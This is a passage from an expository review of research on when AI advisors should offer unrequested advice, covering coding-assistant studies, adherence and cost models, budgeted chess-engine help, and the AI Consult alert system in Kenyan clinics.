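*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025) tested a more active assistant, which could send messages and edit code. It acted when the programmer finished a block of code, ran the program, wrote a comment or stopped typing for a while. Eighteen programmers each used three versions and rated how disruptive they were on a seven-point scale. The version that only answered prompts scored 1.6, a proactive version scored 4.6, and a proactive version with a visible cursor and separate conversation threads scored 3.8. The difference between the two proactive versions could be due to chance, so the evidence that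 a visible cursor helps is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Tasks took about 17 minutes on average, with no significant difference between versions.

The assistant acted unprompted 398 times. Programmers made use of this in 53% of cases, ignored it or didn't notice in 35%, and found it disruptive in 12%. Pauses in typing were a poor signal for when to step in, because people who had stopped were often thinking hard. Chen and colleagues' assistant also relied on pauses, and most students liked the versions that stepped in less often. A one-line summary is easier to ignore than an assistant that starts editing, which may affect how people react.

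In Pu and colleagues' study, the disruption rate per interaction was about 5% when people were writing code they had already planned, under 2% when they were debugging or refactoring, and about 11% in the remaining stages, mostly planning, reading and tidying code. These rates include interactions that the programmers started. Pu and colleagues stress that the largest group of disruptions, 18 out of about 55, came while people were writing planned code, but this stage also had the most interactions. People expect feedback after an error, but they probably don't want a conversation while they are moving lines around.

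Several participants also felt the work was no longer theirs. One said, "The more proactivity there was, the less ownership I felt." Others worried that they didn't understand the finished code well enough to maintain it, although one pointed out that many people work on a company's code anyway.

In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues studied how professional developers reacted to unrequested help during their normal work. Over five days, an assistant in their code editor made 229 offers to improve the quality of their code. The developers could open, dismiss or ignore each offer.

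| When the offer came | Offers | Opened | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the developer had committed (saved and recorded) a set of changes | 155 | 52% | not given |
| After the developer had given the AI an unclear instruction | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After the developer had declined an edit by the AI | 39 | 31% | 62% |

Kuo and colleagues attribute the difference to timing, since a developer who has just committed changes has finished a piece of work. That fits laboratory research on interruptions. However, the offers also differed in content. After a commit, the assistant offered a review, while after a declined edit it tried again at something the developer had just rejected. One developer compared this to advertising. To isolate the effect of timing, the assistant would have to make the same offer at random moments.

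People also responded faster to suggestions they had not requested, averaging 45 seconds compared with 101 for requested ones in Kuo and colleagues' study, and about 19 compared with 35 in Pu and colleagues' study. Both teams took this as a sign that well-timed suggestions are easier to understand. But people may also have checked them less carefully, and Kuo and colleagues timed only suggestions that people went on to accept or copy. Only 27% of their participants rated the suggestions as reliable, so a faster response is not necessarily better.

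### People who don't know that they need help

Giving advice only when asked would avoid many of these problems, but it can't help people who don't notice that anything is wrong. *Should AI Ask First?* (2026), a research summary from the Technical University of Munich, notes that many learners underuse the help available and don't know when it would be useful.

In the programming studies, some participants did not know what help to ask for. A student in Chen and colleagues' experiment said that the assistant raised things they "didn't know to ask for", and another had not known what to ask the ordinary chat. On system-building tasks, 33% of the programs written with proactive help included automated tests, compared with 13% of those written with ordinary chat, although the instructions told everyone to write tests. A developer in Kuo and colleagues' study had followed a library's guide and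 missed that loading a file could fail, so they had no reason to ask about it.

Most of Chen and colleagues' students liked unrequested help, while Harari and Amir's participants, who only imagined it, were less willing to accept it. It helps to explain this difference that the students saw the bugs the assistant found, while the participants judged an offer without seeing whether it solved a problem. Imagined scenes show how people first react to an offer, but they don't measure how good the help is.

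### What makes unrequested advice easier to accept

A person's expertise matters mostly relative to the advisor's. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference in benefit between beginners and advanced Python users. In Adam and colleagues' experiment, however, the threat to developers depended on whether the agent was better than they were. A person's view of their skill may matter as much as the skill itself. In Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment on financial decisions, people who rated themselves highly were the ones who accepted more advice when the AI didn't always give it.

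High stakes strengthen the case for speaking, but they can also make people more defensive. Few physicians would take it personally if an alert told them that a patient's kidney function had dropped. But an alert that a diagnosis may be wrong reflects on the physician's skill, so it probably needs better evidence and more tact, even if the danger to the patient is the same.

Wording is the easiest condition to change. Diebel and colleagues' agent could have offered help without mentioning how slow the user was. In advertising, Zemack-Rugar, Moore and Fitzsimons (2017) found that commands such as "Call now" provoke more reactance in customers who are committed to a brand than in those who are not, so a good relationship does not make people more tolerant of a bossy tone. Harari and Amir suggest presenting help as ideas that build on the person's draft, but they did not test this. Fitzsimons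 and Lehmann suggest giving reasons for a recommendation, but doubt that this would always work. For the levofloxacin order, the software could show the latest kidney result and the usual dose for that result, and let the physician draw the conclusion.

Messages should also be easy to dismiss. An early version of Kuo and colleagues' assistant opened the chat panel by itself, which developers found intrusive, so the team replaced this with a small prompt near the cursor. One developer still complained about having to close the dialogs. Several students in Chen and colleagues' study wanted to be able to turn the suggestions off or change how often they appeared. None of the three programming studies varied only how easy messages were to dismiss, so it is unclear how much making this easier would reduce irritation.

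### Which costs last

People lose only minutes to an interruption or a contradiction, unless it leads to an error that nobody catches. Irritation has longer effects if it makes people ignore later messages or switch the advisor off. The loss of ownership and understanding that Pu and colleagues' participants described could last longest, because people who don't understand their code will have trouble changing it later. Participants worried about this, but each worked on only three short tasks, so nobody measured a long-term effect.

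The evidence on threat and reactance covers an even shorter period, because those experiments recorded people's reactions right after a single piece of advice. Over time, people might get used to an advisor that is often right, or they might resent each correction more.

The longest of the three programming trials, by Kuo and colleagues, lasted five days. The share of offers that developers opened stayed about the same, which the team takes as evidence that developers did not tire of them. But the number of active users fell from 18 to 8. If the most irritated developers left first, the rate among those who remained could have stayed steady even while the assistant was driving people away. A longer trial would have to randomly assign people to different amounts of advice and keep following those who switch it off.

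## Weighing the benefit of advice against its cost

Advice that interrupts or annoys people can still be worth giving if it prevents enough mistakes. An advisor has to weigh the expected benefit of a message against the interruption and annoyance it causes, and the benefit depends on whether the person will listen.

The comparison is simplest when there are only two options. If the person and the AI would both choose correctly, or both wrongly, they favour the same option and advice changes nothing. Advice helps if the person would be wrong, the AI is right and the person follows it. It does harm if the person would be right, the AI is wrong and the person follows it anyway. The advisor should therefore speak if

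θ [P(person wrong, AI right) · G − P(person right, AI wrong) · L] > c,

where G is the gain from correcting a mistake, L is the loss from causing one, and c is the advising cost, which the person bears whether or not they follow the advice. Adherence, θ, here means the probability that the person gives up their own choice when the advice contradicts it. Horvitz's threshold rests on a similar comparison, but without a term for people who ignore the help.

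Suppose there is a 30% chance that the physician is about to make a mistake and the software has the right answer, and a 10% chance of the reverse. If G and L are both 10 points, the expected gain from following the advice is 3 − 1 = 2 points. With a cost of 0.6 points and an adherence of 50%, the expected benefit is 1.0 points, so the software should speak up. If adherence is only 20%, the benefit drops to 0.4 points and the software should stay silent. The benefit equals the cost when adherence is 30%.

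The result changes if the software can read the physician's draft order before advising. It then needs to send a message only when its recommendation differs from the order, which happens in 40% of cases. At 20% adherence, each message is now worth 0.4 / 0.4 = 1.0 points, so advising is worthwhile again. Physicians may find late advice harder to accept, but adherence would have to fall below 12% before silence became better. A message that contradicts the physician's plan probably takes more effort to deal with than one that confirms it, so c may also be higher than 0.6. At 20% adherence, c could still rise to 1.0 before advising stopped being worthwhile.

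### Adherence is more than one number

People may follow good advice more often than bad advice, or less often. The inequality then needs two adherence rates, one for each term in the bracket. The table uses the same probabilities and points as before. "Overall" is the share of contradicting advice that the person follows.

| Overall adherence | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Expected benefit | Speak at a cost of 0.6? |
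|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.0 | Yes |
| 50% | 40% | 80% | 0.4 | No |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.4 | No |
| 20% | 25% | 5% | 0.7 | Yes |

Someone who follows one message in five can therefore be a better candidate for advice than someone who follows half. A hospital that records only how often physicians accept alerts cannot tell which physicians are the better candidates.

Whether people follow advice also depends on what it recommends. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), an algorithm recommended one of two prices to people who set prices over repeated rounds. They followed recommendations of the higher price 50% to 79% of the time and recommendations of the lower price less often. The paper suggests that people accept such an algorithm in principle but reject recommendations that look costly to follow.

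For many decisions, people can also follow advice partway. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) describes an experiment that gave people different AI recommendations for a pension portfolio. Their final portfolios reflected only about 28% to 40% of the difference between the recommendations. Nearly a fifth of participants changed nothing, and the rest moved partway and made other changes unrelated to the advice.

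Moving partway towards advice can be better than following it completely some of the time. If harm grows with the square of the distance from the best portfolio, someone who moves a third of the way towards good advice removes 56% of the harm, while someone who follows it completely one time in three removes only 33% on average. If the advice is bad and the person already had the best portfolio, moving a third of the way does only 11% of the possible harm, compared with an average of 33% for following it completely one time in three. An advisor that treats people who move a third of the way as having an adherence of one third would underrate its good advice and overrate the damage from its bad advice.

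### Advice during a series of decisions

One piece of advice can affect many later decisions, and the advisor may get further chances to speak. Chen and colleagues include both in their model of adherence. At each step, the advisor recommends an action or chooses "defer" and stays silent. Each recommendation subtracts a penalty β from the advisor's reward, so β corresponds to c.

The best policy speaks if advising now raises the expected total by more than β compared with staying silent for this one step. Both totals assume that the advisor behaves optimally afterwards, and both subtract the penalties for later advice. Chen and colleagues also prove a simpler condition that holds wherever the best policy gives advice:

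Q*(s, a) − Vᴴ(s) ≥ β.

Q*(s, a) is the expected reward, before penalties, if the advisor recommends a now and then makes the best choice at each later step, whether that is recommending an action or staying silent. Vᴴ(s) is the expected reward if it stays silent until the end. The advisor never speaks when this recommendation and all the advisor's later help would together add less than β to the expected reward.

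The condition can hold even when the advisor should still wait. Suppose a player will do fine for the next two moves and then lose two points by hitting a wall. With a β of 0.3, the condition already holds, because good advice from here on is worth two points. But the advice is only useful just before the wall, and speaking earlier would add penalties without any benefit.

Chen and colleagues tested the model on a version of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird has to collect stars and avoid walls. Their map began with mostly stars, then had mostly walls, and ended with both. One simulated player always went for the stars and another always avoided walls. With the penalty β set to 0.3, the advisor gave the first player almost no advice until the walls began. It mostly left the second player alone among the walls and helped with the stars. So the same penalty led to different advice for the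 two players, without any rule about which parts of the game were important.

The advisor also has to learn how people respond to advice. One of Chen and colleagues' methods starts by assuming that the person will follow all advice, and lowers that estimate when the data show otherwise. Another explores the game first and then computes advice for any value of β, so a person could ask for more or less advice without retraining. But the exploration can take a long time. The proven upper bound on the number of games it needs grows with the fifth power of a game's length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by 32. That may be acceptable with simulated players, but a physician would not put up with so much bad advice.

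### Why the best decision can be bad advice

Partial adherence can also change what the advisor should recommend. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) shows this with a small example that can be read as a choice between treatments. A physician's usual treatment is worth 0.50, and a new one is worth 0.55 if managed correctly. The software recommends the new treatment and the correct way to manage it, but if the physician adopts the treatment and then manages it out of habit, the result is −0.45.

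With adherence θ at each step, the physician follows both recommendations with probability θ², follows only the first with probability θ(1 − θ), and otherwise uses the familiar treatment. The average result is

0.55 θ² − 0.45 θ(1 − θ) + 0.50 (1 − θ) = 0.50 + θ(θ − 0.95).

| Adherence at each step | Average result |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.275 |
| 90% | 0.455 |
| 95% | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.55 |

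A physician who follows 90% of the advice does worse than one who gets no advice. The software should recommend the new treatment only if the physician follows more than 95% of its advice. Otherwise, it should recommend the familiar treatment, even though the new one is better in principle. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that ignoring partial adherence can cause an arbitrarily large loss at any adherence rate strictly between 0 and 100%.

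The chess player who cannot follow up an engine's sacrifice has a similar problem, but in that case the advisor has only one chance to help. The physician's advisor is present at both steps, yet a small chance that the physician will ignore the second recommendation is enough to cancel the benefit of the first.

Partial adherence can also be useful. In a second version of the example, the physician's own way of managing the new treatment is better than the software's. Someone who follows half of the advice then averages 0.775, compared with 0.55 for the software alone and 0.50 for the physician alone.

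The solution is to account for the person's likely behaviour when planning. For each possible recommendation, the software averages the result if the person follows it and the result if they do what they usually do, and it does the same for all later steps. As long as the model is right, this advice can never do worse than no advice, because the software can always recommend what the person would have done anyway. If the person's likelihood of following advice is known only as a range, planning for the lowest value gives the best guaranteed result.

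How much value is lost by assuming that people always follow advice depends on what they do when they ignore it. In a simulated drug-dosing problem, advice that assumed perfect adherence lost up to 6.5% of the achievable value when the physician's habit was to give a low dose, up to 1% when the habit was a medium dose, and almost nothing when it was a high dose. The loss reached 13.3% in a machine-repair problem where the operator's habit was never to repair.

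None of this applies to decisions that don't affect one another. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out that in such cases adherence changes how much a recommendation achieves but not which one is best. The inequality at the start of this section has the same property, since θ multiplies the whole bracket and cannot change its sign. Low adherence is therefore a reason to stay silent, but not to recommend something else.

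### Learning which advice a person accepts

An advisor that uses adherence has to estimate it for the person it advises. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022) developed a method for this, called TeamRules, in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*. The person first makes a series of practice decisions, says how confident they are in each, and accepts or rejects advice that contradicts those decisions. The system uses these responses to estimate how likely the person is to accept a particular piece of contradicting advice. It then learns a set of if-then rules to use as advice and chooses among them based partly on that probability.

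Training takes acceptance into account because wrong advice does no harm if the person rejects it. Suppose a physician accepts 80% of advice about doses and 10% of advice about diagnoses, and the two kinds of case are equally common. Model A is wrong in 10% of each. Model B is wrong in 5% of dose cases and 20% of diagnosis cases. A would be the better replacement for the physician because it makes fewer errors overall (10% against 12.5%). But B is the better advisor, because the physician would accept its errors in only 3% of cases, compared with 4.5% for A.

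The 2022 version gives advice only if the estimated chance that the physician will accept it is at least 50%. This is a poor cut-off when the stakes are high. If the software is 95% sure that the physician's choice is wrong, G and L are both 10, and the chance of acceptance is 40%, the expected benefit is 0.4 × (9.5 − 0.5) = 3.6. That is six times the cost of 0.6, but the software would not give the advice because 40% is below the cut-off.

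*The Value of AI Advice* replaces this cut-off with a comparison of expected losses. If p is the chance that the person accepts the advice and α is the cost of dealing with a contradiction, the expected loss from speaking is

p · (loss from the AI's choice) + (1 − p) · (loss from the person's choice) + α.

The system speaks only if the expected loss with advice is lower than the expected loss from the person's choice alone. This is the section's opening inequality for an advisor that sees the person's draft, with p in place of θ and α in place of c. In this model, advice that agrees with the draft has neither cost nor benefit.

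The paper compares TeamRules with an always-on advisor, which comments on every case and was trained only to be accurate. In one test on heart disease, the simulated physician was right 83% of the time and the always-on advisor 78%. The always-on advisor made the results worse even when there was no penalty for contradicting the physician, while TeamRules either improved them or did no overall harm. In other tests, the always-on advisor was more accurate than the person but still lowered the total value once contradictions were penalized.

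In one simulation, TeamRules advised a physician who diagnosed 90% of men but only 60% of women correctly, and was 97.5% confident about everyone. Most patients were men, but 65% of TeamRules' advice concerned women. The physician was nearly twice as likely to accept this advice as the always-on advisor's advice about women. A version of TeamRules that assumed the physician would always follow its advice was also accurate about women, but the physician rejected its advice more often because it came with less confidence. The method therefore rewards advice for being persuasive as well as correct, which raises concern about the person's autonomy.

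The apparent benefit in another test is less convincing. In that test, missing a case of heart disease counted three times as much as wrongly diagnosing one, and the advisor was not penalized for contradicting the person. TeamRules reduced missed cases by 70%, compared with 26% for the always-on advisor. But it also caused so many false diagnoses that total errors rose by 18%, compared with 41% for the always-on advisor. Among older patients, TeamRules did slightly more harm than good.

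Only 35% of TeamRules' contradictions in that test were right, although it showed an average confidence of 87% in them. The gap arises because TeamRules calculates confidence from all the cases a rule covers, including easy ones where the physician agrees. With the weights in this test, advice that is right 35% of the time can still be worthwhile, since 0.35 × 3 is more than 0.65 × 1. But a real physician would probably notice that a system showing 87% confidence was wrong about two times in three, and would stop listening. The simulated physician could not do this because its acceptance depended on the stated confidence, not on how earlier advice had turned out.

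All of these results come from simulations in which a program, rather than a physician or loan officer, made the decisions, set the person's confidence and determined whether they accepted the advice. The heart disease and loan cases came from real data, while a third dataset, about employees leaving a company, was fictional. The rules for accepting advice came from earlier research with people, and the tests show that the method works if people follow those rules. Its benefit shrank when the researchers added errors to its estimate of whether people would accept advice.

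### A price or a budget

Both β and α apply the same penalty to every message, however many the advisor has already sent. A designer could instead limit the number of messages, for example to one per game. The advisor would then have to consider whether the message would be more useful later.

Suppose an advisor has one message left and two orders to come. Advice on the first order is worth 2 points. Advice on the second will turn out to be worth either 0 or 6 points, with equal probability. Saving the message for the second order is worth 3 points on average, so the advisor should stay silent on the first. If messages were unlimited but each one deducted 0.6 points, the advisor should speak on the first order, and speak again on the second if that advice turns out to be worth 6.

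Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, studied this problem to find out how much a chess player can gain by cheating. Two copies of the chess engine Stockfish, both set to the strength of an average club player, played each other, and a full-strength copy could choose a few of White's moves. Scores again run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, and each average came from a million games.

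| Help for White | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.515 |
| One move at a random time | 0.512 |
| Five moves at random times | 0.585 |
| One move, when the gain passes a fixed threshold | 0.656 |
| One move, when the gain is at least the value of waiting | 0.705 |
| Two moves, fixed thresholds | 0.762 |
| Two moves, compared with the value of waiting | 0.822 |
| Three moves, fixed thresholds | 0.838 |

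One well-timed move was worth far more than five at random. The waiting rule used the engine's move if

gain now ≥ value of waiting + margin.

A model trained on 100,000 earlier games estimated the value of waiting, which is the largest gain still likely to come up. Keren chose the margin by trying different values.

The waiting rule beat the fixed threshold by about 0.05 with one move, but waiting may not explain the whole difference. The fixed threshold used how much the engine's move improved the position, while the waiting rule used the move's estimated effect on the final result. Testing a fixed threshold on the estimated effect would show how much of the difference came from waiting and how much from the change in measure.

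With a budget of three moves, the best fixed thresholds were 0.133 for the first, 0.147 for the second and 0.193 for the third. The advisor can use the first move on a moderate gain because it has two left, but it should save the last one for a larger gain. Near the end of the game, the value of waiting falls towards zero, so even a small gain justifies using a leftover move. The advisor would have no reason to change its threshold in either way if it had a penalty for each move instead of a budget.

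Penalizing each message and limiting the number of messages become equivalent if the limit only has to hold on average. Chen and colleagues describe a person who wants advice no more than D times in a game. If D is an average over many games, the advisor can raise the penalty per message, β, until the expected number of messages falls to D, though it may have to alternate between two policies to hit D exactly. The resulting penalty equals the value of one more message. Keren suggests an average limit as a next step for chess, because only 44% of games used all three of the allowed moves.

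For prescribing, an average limit on alerts makes more sense than a strict one. With a strict limit of five per shift, the software might have none left when a dangerous order came up. With an average limit, it can send ten on a bad day and none on a good one. Physicians may also find it easier to say how many alerts they can tolerate than to choose a value for β, so a hospital could ask them for that number and convert it into β.

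Keren's figures are too optimistic for people. Human players of the same rating are worse at turning a good position into a win, which Keren estimates would reduce the score with one move from 0.71 to about 0.63. The figures also come from games in which White always played the recommended move.

### Putting costs and benefits on one scale

These methods work only if the cost of advising and the cost of decision errors are measured in the same unit. *The Value of AI Advice* measures both by how many contradictions are as bad as one wrong decision, which was ten for the overconfident physician. If each contradiction takes a minute to resolve, this equates a wrong diagnosis of heart disease with ten minutes of a physician's time, which seems far too little. The figure is easier to defend if contradictions also make the physician less willing to listen, but then the cost depends on what happened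 before, and α should not be constant.

The person burdened by advice is often not the person who benefits. For example, advice may take up a physician's time but spare a patient the wrong dose. Weighing the two requires a judgment about how much trouble for one person is acceptable for another's safety, which a data set of past decisions cannot provide.

A designer needs an exact figure for the cost of an alert only when the expected benefit is close to the range of plausible costs. In the example at the start of this section, speaking is the right choice at 50% adherence for any cost below 1.0. If everyone involved agrees that the cost is below 1.0, they don't need to agree on the exact figure.

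### When advice changes the person

Most of these calculations also treat adherence as stable. Chen and colleagues' model, for example, does not let it depend on how useful earlier advice was. Steyvers and Mayer drop this assumption, and their advisor no longer needs a preset penalty for giving advice. In their simulation, people get every familiar task right on their own but only 30% of unfamiliar ones, and the AI is always right. Suppose a person who currently follows all advice receives a redundant message, which lowers their adherence to 70%. If the next task is unfamiliar, their chance of getting it right with advice falls from 100% to 79%, an expected loss of about a fifth of a correct decision. If only familiar tasks follow, the message does not reduce their accuracy.

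In an illustrative run of 100 decisions, the simulated person got 91% right when the advisor took this effect into account, 85% with constant advice and 77% with none. In broader tests with the same settings for the person, the gap between the first two was smaller (86.6% and 83.6%). It disappeared when people got only 80% of familiar tasks right, because constant advice was then the best policy. Selective advice is most useful when there are many decisions that people almost never get wrong.

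Steyvers and Mayer have no behavioural data, and two of their assumptions are generous. They assume that people can tell whether they would have been right without the advice, and that people become more willing to listen after ignoring advice and making a mistake. The second assumption requires people to find out about their mistakes, but a physician may never learn that a patient's drug built up after discharge.

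Experiments suggest that adherence depends on how the advisor behaves, but the cause is less clear. In their finance experiment, Wolczynski and colleagues told people with the selective AI that it gave advice only when that advice would be highly valuable. This description may have raised acceptance among the self-confident participants more than the AI's silence did. Either way, a designer who measures adherence under constant advice and then switches to selective advice may be using the wrong θ.

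Adherence is also hard to track over time. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet note that when the person would have taken the recommended action anyway, nobody can tell whether they followed the advice. An advisor that speaks before people choose therefore learns about adherence only when it knows they would otherwise have done something else.

Finally, the calculations assume that someone who rejects the advice decides as well as they would have without it. This assumption fails if the advice makes people look less carefully. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) analyses advice that arrives before a person has decided how much information to gather. In its mathematical model, the person's final decision can get worse even if they respond sensibly to the advice and to the effort of gathering more information.

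Suppose a correct dose is worth 10 points to a physician, and the effort of repeating a blood test takes away 2. Without advice, the physician is right 60% of the time without the test and 95% with it. The test is worthwhile, since 9.5 − 2 = 7.5 is more than 6. If software gives a recommendation first, the physician is right 85% of the time without the test and 97% with it. Skipping the test then gives 8.5 points and doing it gives 9.7 − 2 = 7.7, so the physician skips it. The physician is better off by one point, but the patient's chance of getting the right dose has dropped from 95% to 85%.

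An advisor that relied on past records would miss this, because in those records the physician is right 95% of the time and could safely reject bad advice. Once the physician has skipped the test, their own judgment is right only 60% of the time. The software could avoid the problem by waiting for the test result before making its recommendation, or by recommending the test instead of a dose.

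## Silent, optional and mandatory alerts: the AI Consult system in Kenyan clinics

An advisor can stay silent, show a small symbol that the person may click on, or lock the screen until the person acknowledges a warning. Prescribing software has used both kinds of alert for years, and physicians have grown used to ignoring them.

### Alerts that physicians click past

Conventional prescribing software follows fixed rules, such as warning about an interaction whenever a patient's prescriptions include two drugs on a list of risky pairs. Physicians usually override these warnings, meaning they dismiss them and keep the order. A review, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, cites override rates for drug-interaction alerts of 49% to 96% in different health systems, with a median of 87%. It also describes a large academic hospital where staff received an average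 of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant, which left about four useful ones. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to send 75% fewer alerts. Even if the redesign removed only insignificant alerts, about two-thirds of the remaining 12 would still have been insignificant.

Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore warnings after receiving too many of little value. Clinicians can get into the habit of overriding alerts and then click past warnings that could prevent harm, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance and overrode alerts more often than those who received fewer than 10. The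 alerts may not be the only cause, since a hectic shift would produce more alerts and also leave nurses less attention for each one.

A high override rate does not prove that clinicians are tired of alerts. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* notes that the alert may have been a duplicate, or the clinician may have had a good reason to go ahead. At the hospital with 48 alerts per admission, every override could have been correct, even at a rate of 92%.

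One remedy is to grade alerts by how hard they are to ignore. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital with three grades. The system intercepted 96.9% of the prescriptions that set off a mandatory alert, 54.2% of those that set off a warning and 1.0% of those that set off a reminder (517 of more than 52,000). These figures don't show that the hospital should make every alert mandatory, because the grades also covered different problems. Wrong doses mostly set off warnings, for example, while doubtful reasons for prescribing a drug set off reminders, and physicians might correct a wrong dose more readily whatever the grade of the alert.

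### A button that confident clinicians did not press

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a one-year internship and then diagnose and prescribe on their own. They see patients of all ages with almost any complaint. Fixed rules cover only part of that work, so in 2024 Penda introduced AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to comment on the visit as a whole.

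In the first version, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. Korom and colleagues report that they used it in about 60% of visits. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower figure of 47% after eight months, up from 4% at the start. Some of the clinicians interviewed for that study saved the tool for complex or unclear cases. Obong'o and colleagues warn that overconfidence makes a tool like this less useful, because clinicians who feel sure of themselves don't ask for help even when they need it.

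Clinicians who did press the button often changed nothing afterwards. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits in which a clinician had asked for the most detailed kind of advice. In 62% of these visits, the advice led to no change in the record. In 362 visits, the clinician kept a potentially harmful plan even though the model had given helpful guidance.

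The physicians also found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%). Clinicians adopted these at least partly in 58% of cases, but acted on beneficial advice in only 22%. They may have followed the harmful advice more often because it was easier to follow, rather than because they preferred it. When Agweyu and colleagues checked the most serious cases, they found that the model had mostly failed to flag a problem, such as a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician can "follow" such advice by doing nothing, but has to change the plan to follow a useful correction.

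### One check, three ways to show the result

The second version, from January 2025, runs automatically. Whenever a clinician finishes typing and leaves one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medication), the software sends the record so far, without the patient's identity, to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees | What the clinician has to do |
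|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concern | A tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A ringing bell | Nothing, but can open the message |
| Red | Safety-critical concern | A pop-up | Read and acknowledge it before continuing |

The clinician makes the decision even after a red alert, and can acknowledge it and carry on with the same plan. If the clinician changes the record, the model checks it again and may return a different colour.

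In one visit that Korom and colleagues describe, a clinician diagnosed tonsillitis in a two-year-old who had been vomiting. The child's blood test showed anaemia, which the clinician had not listed. AI Consult returned a red alert, and the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis.

A yellow alert can matter just as much. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought the child had a cold, but a yellow alert suggested a heart check because the child's pulse was high. Njeri heard a whoosh through the stethoscope and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri finds the advice helpful about half the time.

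The model returned 155,450 responses to clinicians during the 2025 study, or between seven and eight per visit. Interrupting clinicians with every response would have made the system unusable, so the boundaries between the colours are very important.

Penda sets these boundaries in words, in its instructions to the model, whereas Horvitz's email assistant uses numerical thresholds. For clinical notes, Penda tells the model to use red only for serious gaps, such as no abdominal examination when the patient may have appendicitis, and not for a missing sexual history when the patient has a mild sore throat. Korom and colleagues describe red as meaning a high probability or a high severity of harm, so a red alert may concern an unlikely but dangerous problem.

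Clinical staff can read and edit a threshold written in words without knowing any statistics. But written rules can conflict. The published instructions for vital signs list a breathing complaint with no recorded breathing rate under yellow, but further down they list the same omission as a trigger for red. A threshold in words also gives Penda no probability to compare with how often the alerts are right.

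### What Penda changed after watching clinicians

The new version at first had only red pop-ups. Testing showed that many problems were worth mentioning but did not justify an interruption, so Penda added the yellow bell.

Red alerts also appeared too often at first. The model kept objecting to missing details in patients' histories. Korom and colleagues considered these objections reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required clinicians to document visits very differently, so Penda loosened the rule. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) also describes alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children. Such alerts can be medically sound, but they were not useful to Penda, whose clinics don't routinely take these readings.

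Another fault was in the trigger. If a red alert about an earlier field appeared while a clinician was still writing the clinical notes, clicking to acknowledge it counted as leaving the notes, so the software sent them to the model unfinished. The model could then return another red alert because the notes were incomplete, and acknowledging that one would start the process again. Engineers stopped the loop by no longer counting the acknowledgement as a trigger. The severity threshold was not at fault, and raising it would only have hidden the problem.

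Green responses originally produced no symbol, which was supposed to save time. But clinicians could not tell whether the model had found no problems or was still working, so they waited in case a warning was coming. Penda added the green tick to show that the check was complete.

Speed mattered for the same reason. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and saw that responses were arriving too late to be useful, because many clinics were calling the model at once. They rewrote the software so that responses took less than three seconds on average. Penda also kept GPT-4o instead of switching to a model that reasons for longer before answering.

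Some of the delay came from clinicians who wrote up visits afterwards. By the time they got an alert, the patient might already have collected the medicine. Penda coached them to write their notes during the visit.

### The 2025 study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 57 clinicians who had AI Consult with 49 who did not. They report 39,849 visits, although the visits in the two groups add up to 39,579. For the comparison group, the model ran in "shadow mode". The software recorded the model's responses without showing them, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received.

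The first month was a trial period with some training. By the end of it, clinicians who saw the red alerts were resolving hardly more of the problems than clinicians who didn't. The main measure was the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the model's last response about some part of the visit was still red. This share was 35% to 40% in both groups at the start. Penda's staff reviewed the alerts and found them generally good, so poor advice did not seem to be the main reason problems went unresolved. Some clinicians may have disagreed with the alerts, and others may not have seen or read them.

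Penda then began what it calls active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained how they used the tool, and staff coached individual clinicians. Each clinician also received their own left-in-red rate and a comparison with their peers, which surprised many of them. The rate dropped to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% in the comparison group. But the clinicians with the highest rates improved at first and then slipped back by the end.

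To measure errors, 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. The table shows how much lower the error rate was with AI Consult, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A negative number means more errors.

| | First month | Main period, with coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic errors | 6.4% (−5.6% to 17.1%) | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
| Treatment errors | 4.3% (−3.0% to 11.1%) | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |

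In absolute terms, these figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29% in the main period, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. Coaching probably explains part of the improvement over the first month. But Penda also fixed the software and revised the instructions during that month, and clinicians were getting used to the tool, so the study can't isolate the effect of coaching.

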